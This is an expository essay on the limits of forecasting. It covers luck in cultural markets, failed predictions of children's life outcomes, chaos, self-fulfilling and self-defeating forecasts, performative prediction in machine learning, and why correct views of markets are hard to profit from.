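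Quality still mattered. A song's average success across the eight worlds was closely related to how much people liked it when they couldn't see the counts. The most appealing songs had the most variable results, so failures were easier to predict than hits. The amount of luck also depended on how people searched. In a follow-up with 2,930 mostly older participants, who listened to about twice as many songs each, the worlds differed less from one another. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because good songs were less likely to go unheard. Unlike Music Lab, real markets have advertising, critics and famous names, and how much luck affects success in them is still unknown.

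Knowing how strongly each visitor tends to copy others would not have been enough to predict the winner, which also depended on who arrived early and what they happened to click on. Salganik and Watts give another example of how hard it is to predict group outcomes from individual psychology. People's valuations drift towards whatever number they have just seen, and even estate agents value a house more highly after seeing a falsely high asking price. This effect alone would make an auction with a higher starting price end at a higher price, but in real auctions the opposite can happen, probably because a low starting price attracts more bidders.

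### Predicting how children's lives will go

The popularity of songs and posts may be unusually hard to predict because people copy each other's choices. School grades and evictions should depend less on copying, and social scientists have far better data on them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that tested how well researchers could predict both.

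The data came from a study of families in large US cities whose children were born around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, visited their homes and tested the children's abilities. The competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families to build their models with, and kept back the rest for scoring.

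Of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions, none did well. The best *R*² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an *R*² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be if you predicted the average for every child. A simple model with four variables beat many of the teams, and the best entries were only somewhat better than it. Its variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status, her education, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

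Averaging the teams' predictions helped little, because the teams made nearly the same errors despite using a wide range of methods. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Every team predicted most families well and did badly on the same few, mostly those with unusual outcomes such as very low grades or an eviction. This suggests that the information needed to predict those cases was either missing from the data or too hard to extract from a sample of this size.

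Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed, including many families with children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. For some of these children, the important events happened after age nine. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75 for a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

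In other cases, the survey could have captured the relevant facts but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. The survey had no question about neighbours like that. Lola's average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04. At age nine, Hennessey told the interviewers that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. This put her in the same category as children whose mothers were merely distant, although she and her mother physically fought. Her average was 1.25, compared with a prediction of 2.71.

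A better survey could have recorded Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights, but no survey at age nine could have recorded the death of Bella's father. The interviews are good evidence of where the errors come from, but they can't measure how much each source contributes. Many children lose a parent or play video games without their grades falling sharply.

Adding more questions reduces the differences among children who look identical in the data, but it also makes the average outcome for each combination of answers harder to learn. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no answers, there would have been 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model can't learn the average for each combination from a few thousand families, so it has to generalise from children who are only roughly alike.

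Far more data and newer AI methods may not solve the problem. Yan and Rahal thought that administrative records, children's essays and generative AI were beginning to make high accuracy possible, but a more recent competition to predict births produced less encouraging results. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026), one team scored 0.59, where 1 is perfect, by applying a standard machine-learning method to about 100 variables that its members had chosen by hand. Another team scored 0.57 with a language model trained on "books of life", which were biographies of individuals generated from official records. According to the team, most of that performance came from a conventional model's prediction that they had inserted into each biography, and a version without it did worse.

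The competition limited how much computing power each team could use, so its results are weak evidence of what the largest language models could do. But births remained hard to predict even though records for a whole population largely removed the shortage of cases that hampered the Fragile Families teams. The missing information is probably about things that official records don't cover, or events that had not happened yet.

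### Small differences that grow

Even a system with no randomness can be unpredictable. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two almost identical starts soon lead to unrelated results. If the initial error grows at a rate λ, then after a time *t* it has been multiplied by *e*^(λ*t*). A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, which gives

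horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, making the initial measurement ten times more precise always adds the same amount of time to the horizon, however good the measurement already was.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with an idealised game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball's path is off by a small distance of *b* centimetres, it hits the curved edge of a disk at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs from the expected angle by at least *b*/2 radians. The bounce doubles this error, so the ball's direction is off by at least *b* radians. By the time the ball has travelled the 5 cm to the next disk, it is at least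 5*b* centimetres off its expected path. The uncertainty therefore grows about fivefold with every bounce, and λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce.

If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 2 cm, the size of a disk's radius, the formula gives these horizons:

| Initial error in the ball's position | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 bounces |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 bounces |
| Width of an atom (0.0000001 mm) | 11.9 bounces |

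Measuring the ball's position 125 times more precisely extends the prediction by only three bounces, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce (5 × 5 × 5 = 125). At precisions finer than the width of an atom, quantum mechanics limits the prediction, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict the ball for more than about 12 bounces.

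Good pinball players beat bad ones by a wide margin, even though the ball's motion is chaotic in parts of the table. They keep it away from those parts by catching it with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that return it to them. Outside games, people can often do the same by choosing plans that don't depend on things they can't predict.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an even simpler example, a sequence that starts at 0.5 and in which each new number is the square of the previous one minus 1.9. With an initial error of one ten-billionth, a forecaster can follow the sequence for 49 steps before the prediction is off by more than half. Making the initial error a million times smaller extends this only to 74 steps. Yet anyone can predict that every number will lie between −2 and 2.

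Weather is the best-known practical case. According to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, after about 10 days simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than a guess based on the local climate record, which is the weather forecaster's base rate. *As good as it gets*, a paper on estimating the best possible forecasting performance, puts the practical limit at about two weeks. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that caps local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data. Meteorologists usually explain the cap by saying that small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in precision extends the forecast by less than the last. The formula alone would not produce a fixed cap, since better measurements would always add some time.

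Nobody has shown that whole societies are chaotic in this sense. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds some of the clearest evidence in road traffic, where flow rates can vary chaotically. It gives two reasons to doubt claims of chaos in financial markets: so many things influence prices that chaos is hard to tell from noise, and traders would exploit any pattern until it disappeared. For societies, the question resembles the old debate among historians about whether one person can change the course of history, and it is just as unsettled. There is no accepted value of λ for a country or an economy, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for politics the way Heninger did for pinball. Unlike storms, people can also react to a forecast.

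Outcomes in Music Lab were sensitive to early events, as they are in chaotic systems, but with cumulative advantage much of the uncertainty is at the beginning. This is why a film's opening weekend is such a good guide to its total sales. In a chaotic system, a forecast gets steadily worse the further ahead it extends, and the system is no easier to predict tomorrow than it is today.

### Which totals stay predictable

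Many social totals are easy to predict even though the individual cases are not. Suppose each of a million women has an independent 5% chance of giving birth next year. Nobody can confidently say which of them will, but the expected total is 50,000, and about 95% of the time the actual number will be within 440 of that, or less than 1%. The same pattern appears on Twitter. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a model explained only about a third of the variation in how far individual posts spread, but the *R*² between average predictions and average results was about 0.98.

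Population forecasts have an advantage because next year's 40-year-olds are this year's 39-year-olds, adjusted for deaths and migration. Seasonal demand is predictable because it follows the same pattern each year. Demand for heating rises every winter, for example, so forecasters have many past cases that closely resemble the one they are trying to predict.

Large numbers help only if individual surprises are mostly independent. If a recession cut every woman's chance of giving birth from 5% to 4.5%, the total would fall by 5,000, more than ten times the margin of 440. Copying has a similar effect. Each Music Lab world combined the choices of about 700 people, but the surprises didn't cancel because people's choices reinforced each other. Some features of the result were still fairly stable. The Gini coefficient stayed between 0.45 and 0.56 in all eight worlds of the second run, so a forecaster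 who had seen a few of them could have predicted roughly how unequal the next would be, though not which song would win.

Heninger and Johnson make the same distinction for chaotic systems. The long-run statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, so people can know that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day. But they warn that in some systems the statistics themselves shift unpredictably. Forecasts of birth rates and energy demand can fail for this reason when a war, a pandemic or a new technology changes how people live, because past cases no longer resemble the future.

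## How a forecast changes the thing it forecasts

Chaos and luck limit forecasts, but forecasters also face the problem that people may change their plans when they hear or guess a forecast. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing from Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover that stops once on the way. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out and wait at the earlier stop, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. The reasoning never reaches a final answer because each man has to take the other's prediction into account.

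Real people usually give up after a step or two of this reasoning. In game theory, which Morgenstern later helped to found, the better answer is for Holmes to choose at random. If he cares only about escaping, he can toss a fair coin, which gives Moriarty a 50% chance of catching him whichever station Moriarty picks. Even if Moriarty knew about the coin, he could do no better than a forecast of 0.5, which always gets a Brier score of 0.25.

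A reflexive forecast changes the outcome it describes when people act on it. Some reflexive forecasts defeat themselves. If farmers believe a forecast of a wheat shortage, for example, they may plant more wheat and prevent it. Others fulfil themselves, as when depositors hear that a bank will fail and rush to withdraw their money. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reports that Morgenstern argued accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself.

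### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts from the same year, replied that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions in advance. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 0.4 + 0.3*p* when a pollster announces a share of *p*. Announcing 0.52 yields 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.556, so the forecast is too low. The only forecast that comes true is the solution of

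*p* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*

which is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571. A pollster who didn't know the formula could approach this number by trial and error over a series of similar elections. Announcing 0.556 the next time would yield 0.567, and announcing that would yield 0.570, because each round removes 70% of the remaining error.

At least one forecast will match the result it influences if the outcome has a lower and an upper limit and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. A vote share, for example, has to lie between 0 and 1. When the forecast is 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and when the forecast is 1, the result can't be higher. As the forecast rises gradually from 0 to 1, the two must therefore be equal at some point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

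A forecast can be correct in this sense and still be useless. Suppose drivers choose between a bridge and a tunnel and try to avoid each other, so that when a radio station announces that a share *p* will take the bridge, a share 1 − *p* does. Announcing 0.8 sends 80% of the traffic into the tunnel. The only correct forecast is 0.5, and it gives no driver a reason to prefer either route. The station won't find 0.5 by trial and error if it announces the previous day's result each morning. If it starts at 0.8, its forecasts will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

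In other situations, any of several forecasts would come true if people believed it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do and "hermits" if they do the opposite. Depositors are trackers, so there will be a bank run if they all expect one and there won't be if nobody does. Palacio-Vera concludes that when trackers fully believe a forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if a correct private forecast was impossible. The forecaster is then controlling the outcome more than foreseeing it, which works only if the forecaster is credible.

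The 1954 result shows that a correct forecast exists, but finding it can be very hard. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know how the whole system works, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the election example, if the announcement had half the expected effect, the candidate's share would be 0.4 + 0.15*p*. The pollster who announced 0.571 would have predicted a comfortable win in a two-way race, but the candidate would lose with 48.6%.

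Researchers disagree on which way voters react to a forecast. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues discuss a bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leading party, and an underdog effect, in which they move towards the trailing one. They note that published studies differ on the strength of each. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* adds that the usual direction is in dispute and may depend on the country and the kind of election. A pollster who adjusted a forecast for its effect on voters could therefore easily make it worse.

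Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon refuted the claim that public forecasts must fail, but they did not show that forecasters can usually get them right. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

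### When acting on a forecast breaks it

A government can also change what it forecasts by acting on a forecast it never announces. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that an equation fitted to past behaviour may stop predicting accurately once a government uses it to choose a policy, because people adapt to the policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment in some country, in per cent, follows the rule

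unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected, because the wages they agreed in advance are now low relative to the prices they can charge. Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for decades, and everyone expects it to stay there. The government's economists notice that unemployment was 4% in the years when inflation reached 4%. They extrapolate from this and forecast that permanent inflation of 6% would bring unemployment down to 3%.

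The government tries it, and in the first year unemployment does fall to 3%. Then workers and firms come to expect 6% inflation and build it into wages. Unemployment returns to 5%, and inflation is three times as high as before. The pattern in the old data was real, but it depended on people being surprised by inflation, and the government can't keep surprising them with the same policy.

Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and how they form expectations, and then work out how they would respond to each policy. This helps only if people keep the same goals and form expectations in the same way when the policy changes. Many forecasts are also unaffected by the critique. The old relationship between inflation and unemployment would have kept giving good forecasts if the government had not changed its policy, and even under the new policy the forecast was right for a year.

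### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more sweeping argument in the 1950s. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, as the steam engine and antibiotics did. But nobody can use scientific methods to predict a future discovery, because anyone who could describe it in full would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. He argued that the same limit also applies to calculating machines and to whole societies of predictors, however fast they work.

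Popper's argument shows that forecasters can't predict the content of a discovery, but they can still estimate the probability that someone will make one. If mathematicians solved 20 of 100 comparable problems within ten years of first posing them, 0.2 is a sensible forecast for a new problem of that kind, even if the forecaster has no idea how to solve it. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. People who already know something can also predict what others will learn. For example, a drug company that has privately seen a treatment fail can forecast what a rival will find when it tests the same treatment.

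Popper's argument is stronger against questions that nobody can yet write. A forecaster in 1900 could not have given a probability that a government would restrict social media, because the idea of social media did not exist. New knowledge can also make a base rate obsolete, and a forecaster may be unable to tell when that will happen. Both problems grow with the length of the forecast, so they matter very little for a question that closes in three months but a great deal for a forecast of the next fifty years.

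### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turned the older debate into a branch of machine learning. It calls predictions that influence their target "performative", which for most purposes means the same as "reflexive". In one of its examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges the ones it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

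"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two possible aims for a forecaster. A forecasting rule is stable if it does at least as well as any other rule on the data that result from its own use. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each rule is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The two are usually different, as the paper shows with an example about a biased coin, restated here for loans.

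Suppose half of a bank's applicants are in a riskier group and half in a safer one. If *p* is the bank's forecast of the chance that someone in a given group defaults, the actual chance is 0.7 + 0.2 × (*p* − 0.5) for the riskier group and 0.3 + 0.2 × (*p* − 0.5) for the safer one. The table gives the results for the riskier group. For the safer group, each probability is one minus the one shown, so the Brier scores are the same.

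| Rule | Forecast | Share who default | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect of the forecast | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable rule is perfectly calibrated, but the optimal rule gets the best score by exaggerating how risky or safe borrowers are. The exaggeration pushes risky borrowers towards default and safe ones away from it, which makes both groups easier to predict. The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so here it rewards the bank for driving some of its customers into default.

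A forecaster with little influence has less to gain from exaggerating. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) models a prediction market in which the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast, as long as each trader is a small part of the market.

### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. The bank in the example would start at 0.70, see that 74% of the riskier group defaulted, forecast 0.74, see 74.8% default, and so on until it reached the stable forecast of 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable rule if

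ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves upwards around the best rule, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the error changes when the rule or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ.

For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1, meaning that moving the forecast by one point must move the outcome by less than one point. In the election example ε was 0.3, and trial and error worked. In the bridge and tunnel example it was exactly 1, and the forecasts went back and forth forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the sensitivity is too high or the measure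 of error lacks either of the required properties.

The condition fails when reactions jump at a threshold. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose forecast chance of failure is 0.5 or more, and every bank with a lower forecast fails. A forecast of 1 leads to a rescue, so the retrained model forecasts 0. The regulator then does nothing, the bank fails, and the model goes back to forecasting 1. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which no forecast is stable and the optimal forecast is 0.5. Like Moriarty, the forecaster can't settle on a forecast, even though the regulator's rule is completely predictable.

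Using older data can help when forecasts overshoot. Suppose the radio station announced the average of its last two results each morning, starting after 20% and then 80% of drivers had taken the bridge. It would forecast 50%, then 65%, then 42.5%, and the forecasts would gradually settle at 50%. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on data from two past versions of a model, not just the latest, widens the range of cases in which retraining is sure to converge. The improvement is modest, about 15% on the paper's measure of how strongly the data react to the model.

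Retraining can converge to an inaccurate rule. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, the stable and optimal rules are close together if people react weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining reliably converges to the only stable rule, which is the least accurate one available.

Perdomo's proof, the main result of 2025, further sharpens the contrast between calibration and usefulness. It shows that a forecaster can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently without knowing in advance how people will react, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in their reaction. The outcome must stay within fixed limits, and the forecaster must be allowed to choose at random between forecasts. The method uses an existing algorithm that adjusts to its past errors and stays calibrated even against an opponent who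 sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the algorithm's past forecasting rules at random for each new case. The remaining miscalibration shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds makes it about ten times smaller.

This is a strong reply to Morgenstern, but Perdomo also shows how little it can be worth. In his example, an event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is 0.5 or lower, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and 0.501 will be correct on average, since the event happens 51% of the time after a forecast of 0.5 and 49.1% of the time after 0.501. Those forecasts score about 0.25, which is as bad as any fixed forecast can do in this example. Someone who always forecast 0 would be slightly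 miscalibrated, but the event would happen only 1% of the time, for a score of 0.01. Good calibration is therefore much weaker evidence of useful foresight for a reflexive forecast than for a weather forecast.

Nearly all of this work is mathematical. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory with real credit records but simulated how applicants would respond, so the test doesn't measure how strongly actual borrowers react to a bank's model.

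### Who can move the outcome

Influence differs enormously between forecasters. A blogger who predicts what people will watch next month has almost no effect on it, while a large video platform can change what people watch by recommending it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of this ability. Performative power is the average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause with the most influential action open to it:

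*P* = largest value, over the firm's possible actions, of the average expected distance between what people do now and what they would do after the action

Suppose a platform has 1,000 viewers. Its most influential change to the recommendations would make 300 of them watch 20 minutes more cookery a day, make another 100 watch 10 minutes less, and have no effect on the rest. The platform's performative power over cookery viewing is (300 × 20 + 100 × 10)/1,000, or 7 minutes a day. Increases and decreases both add to the total because performative power measures how far the firm can move people in either direction.

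A firm can lower its prediction error by learning more about how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video platform might reward creators for making the same kind of video every week, which would make their audiences more predictable. Hardt and colleagues proved that steering can reduce a firm's average error by at most 4*LP*, compared with learning from past data alone, where *P* is the firm's performative power and *L* is the most that the error can change when behaviour changes by one unit. A firm with very little performative power therefore gains almost nothing by steering.

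Competition can remove this power. Using a simple model, Hardt and colleagues found that two firms offering perfect substitutes can both end up without any, because people who dislike one firm's rule go to the other. In the model, people can switch freely and the firms judge them on a single characteristic, so it probably overstates how much competition reduces this power in practice. A monopoly's power depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives, and is greatest if it can treat each user differently. Many small firms could together have as much power as a monopoly if they colluded.

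Outsiders can estimate a minimum for a platform's power without understanding its whole market. If researchers know how much less often people choose an item when it swaps places with the one below, they know the platform could change people's choices by at least that much. The estimate assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another chooses. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests that organisations consider how serious a model's effects are as well as how strong. A model that strongly affects which songs people hear may need less oversight than one that slightly affects who gets a loan.

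### When secrecy helps

A forecast doesn't affect the outcome if the forecaster tells nobody and does nothing about it. Researchers can therefore test forecasters without influencing the results by keeping forecasts sealed until the questions are settled. But people usually want forecasts so that they can act on them. Acting on a secret forecast still won't change the outcome if the action is too small to matter or if nobody can respond in a way that would change it. A family that expects its country's currency to collapse can move its savings abroad without affecting the exchange rate. A city that expects more 12-year-olds in five years can build a school without changing how many children turn 12.

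Larger actions reveal the forecast to others. An investor who expects a share to rise and buys a lot of it pushes up the price, which then reflects part of the expected rise. A government that moves its army to the border shows the attacker that it expects an invasion. If the attacker then calls off the invasion, the warning looks like a false alarm, although it may have been correct when it was given. An adviser can avoid some of this confusion by giving separate forecasts, such as a 60% chance of invasion if the army stays put and 10% if it moves. But the government can only do one, so the adviser can never test the other forecast.

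Anyone who wants to keep using a secret source also has to hide the reason for their actions. During the Second World War, the British read enemy messages about supply convoys to North Africa. Before attacking a convoy, they usually sent an aircraft to fly within sight of it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. Otherwise, a run of successful attacks could have led the enemy to change its codes, and the British would no longer have known where convoys were going.

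## Why a correct view of a market is hard to profit from

Investors who trade on a forecast reveal part of it, because their trades move the price. They can also be right and earn nothing extra. Suppose Priya expects a chipmaker's profits to double next year, and they do. If other investors expected the same, they had already bid up the shares, and she earns no more than anyone else who owned them. To do better, she has to be right about something the price doesn't yet reflect and buy before other investors correct the price.

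### How trading uses up information

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a merger goes through trades at about 40 cents, and Priya correctly works out that the chance is 50%. Four people each offer to sell 1,000 contracts, at 41, 43, 46 and 50 cents. She buys from the first three, expecting to gain 9, 7 and 4 cents per contract, or $200 in total. She doesn't buy from the fourth because she would expect to gain nothing. The cheapest contract on offer now costs 50 cents, so the next person who works out that the chance is 50% can't expect to profit by buying.

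In practice she would probably make less. Sellers who notice a determined buyer may suspect that she knows something and raise their prices before she has finished buying.

The efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970, holds that prices already reflect the information available to investors, so nobody can profit from that information alone. An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong because some forecasting error is unavoidable. Large forecasting errors in a market are therefore weak evidence that anyone can beat it.

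Even young markets can reflect a lot of expert knowledge. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment had almost the same errors as Bloomberg's consensus of forecasters. Kalshi claims in its own study that its inflation forecasts had errors 40.1% smaller than the consensus, but the company has an obvious interest in that result.

### Why prices cannot be perfect

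Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected everything, investors couldn't earn back the cost of research and would stop doing it. Prices would then no longer reflect new information, and the first person to resume research would make a large profit. A market therefore can't settle in a state where prices reflect everything or in one where nobody does research.

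Suppose that people who trade for reasons such as needing cash lose $10 million a year to better-informed traders, and that research costs each firm $1 million a year. About ten firms can cover their costs. If 20 firms do the research, they lose money and some give up. If only two do it, their large profits attract others. The $10 million loss also shrinks as firms join, because prices become more accurate.

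In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the return on a risky asset is the sum of two parts. Anyone can learn the first part by paying a cost *c*, and nobody can learn the second. Traders who haven't paid try to infer the first part from the price. They can't do it exactly, because the price also rises when the supply of the asset happens to be low. Traders keep switching between paying and not paying until both choices are equally attractive. At that point

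share of the learnable information missing from the price = (*e*^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. The missing share is one minus the squared correlation between the price and the learnable part. If *n* is 1 and 2*ac* is 0.1, the price misses about 10.5% of what research could reveal. Halving the cost of research reduces that to about 5%.

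The amount of random trading doesn't appear in the formula. More random trading makes the price less informative, but it also makes research more profitable, and in the model just enough extra traders pay for research to make up for the lost information. The basic argument assumes only that research costs money. But Grossman and Stiglitz could prove results like this only for a special case, with normally distributed returns and a particular attitude to risk, so the exact formula shouldn't be taken as a description of real markets.

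If all traders are alike, the informed ones end up no better off than the rest once they have paid for their research. A trader who could do the same research much more cheaply than everyone else would keep a profit until rivals caught up.

### Professional investors against the index

Fund managers spend heavily on research, so their results give a rough idea of how much profit is left to find. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of actively managed funds that invest in large US companies did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025 as a whole.

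Active managers tend to do worse against index funds over longer periods. Morningstar (2026) found that just over 40% of active funds of all kinds survived and beat the average comparable index fund in the year to June 2026. Over ten years, only 5% of funds that invest in large, fast-growing US companies did so. Over 20 years, fewer than 1% of those funds did, and 66% closed, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026).

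Beating the market is hard partly because investors together own all of it, so before costs, for every dollar that beats the market's return, another must trail it. Active managers also charge higher fees than index funds. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that even before fees, 67% of large-company accounts run for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025. One likely reason is that a few giant companies can pull up the index, and most portfolios that hold less of them then fall behind.

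Funds that buy other assets did better. Only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds that buy small companies outside the United States trailed their indices in the first half of 2026. Prices in those markets may be easier to beat, but Ganti and colleagues say that managers of the small-company funds had plenty of chances to buy larger foreign companies, which were rising faster. A manager who did that could beat the index without knowing anything special about any small company.

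These figures show that a large research budget doesn't guarantee an edge. They don't prove that managers lack skill, and the tests of fund managers' luck suggested that some probably can beat the market before fees.

### Published patterns fade

Researchers have found many patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well. For example, shares that have recently risen have tended to keep rising for a while. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) examined how 97 such predictors performed after the studies that reported them. For each predictor, they tracked a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest.

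A pattern that a study finds in market returns could have three explanations, which can be separated by what happens to the pattern later. If it was a fluke that researchers found by searching through a lot of data, it should vanish as soon as the study's data end. If it was a reward for taking risk, it should continue after everyone knows about it. If it was a pricing mistake, it should fade once investors read the study and trade on it.

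| Period | Average return per month | Fall from the original result |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in the original study | 0.58% | |
| After those data end, before publication | 0.43% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.24% | 58% |

Flukes probably explain at most the first fall, of 26%, part of which may have come from investors trading on early drafts. McLean and Pontiff estimate that people trading on what they had read caused the remaining 32 percentage points. After publication, trading volume in the affected shares rose, and so did bets against the shares that the studies had predicted would do badly. Returns also fell further for predictors based on shares that are cheap and easy to trade, as one would expect if traders were competing the profit away.

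About two fifths of the original return survived publication. That remainder may be a reward for risk, or a pricing mistake that costs too much to correct. It averaged 0.24% a month, or less than 3% a year, before trading costs, and anyone using these portfolios has to keep trading to hold the right shares. Some patterns didn't fade, and McLean and Pontiff cite an earlier finding that the returns to buying recent winners rose after a 1993 paper described them. Their data end in 2013, so they don't measure how quickly patterns disappear now that computers can read a new paper on the day it comes out.

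### How a tiny edge can make a fortune

If competition leaves only tiny edges, a trader can still get rich by using one often enough. Investors use the term information ratio for the average yearly margin over a benchmark divided by its standard deviation, the same ratio that determined how long a record has to be. The investor Richard Grinold showed in 1989 that, approximately,

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets a year)

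Suppose Priya bets $1 at even odds and is right 50.75% of the time. She gains an average of 0.5075 − 0.4925 = 0.015 dollars per bet, with a standard deviation of almost exactly a dollar, so her skill per bet is 0.015. If she makes 100 bets a year, her information ratio is 0.015 × 10 = 0.15, and she will lose money in about two years out of five. If she makes 10,000, it is 0.015 × 100 = 1.5, and she will lose money in about one year in 15.

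The bets have to be independent, though. If the results of every pair of bets have a correlation of just 0.01, her 10,000 bets reduce risk no better than 99 independent ones would, and her information ratio drops back to 0.15. Even if the bets are independent, a fee of one cent on every dollar she bets leaves her only a third of her edge and lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 0.5.

The figure of 50.75% is how often Renaissance Technologies, the investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, was right, according to Robert Mercer, one of its leaders. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that Mercer told this to a friend. Nobody outside the firm can check the figure, and it may have been a loose remark.

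The returns of the firm's Medallion fund have better support, although Renaissance doesn't publish them. Zuckerman reports an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees from 1988 to 2018. US Senate investigators looking into the firm's taxes had access to bank records, and their 2014 report described millions of trades a year and tens of billions of dollars in profits. This supports the scale of Zuckerman's figures but doesn't confirm each year's return.

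If his figures are right, luck is not a plausible explanation. Medallion made money before fees in all 31 years. A fund with an even chance of making money each year would have about a one in two billion chance of doing that, and far fewer than two billion funds have ever existed. The yearly returns had a standard deviation of about 32%, so the ratio of average to standard deviation was about 2.1. Reaching that ratio with a skill of 0.015 per bet takes about 20,000 independent bets a year, according to the formula. The 50.75% figure is therefore at least consistent with the returns, since a fund that makes millions of trades could easily be making 20,000 independent bets. The same ratio could also come from a larger edge on fewer bets, and some of the profit may come from trading more cheaply than rivals instead of predicting better. Heavy borrowing also magnified the returns.

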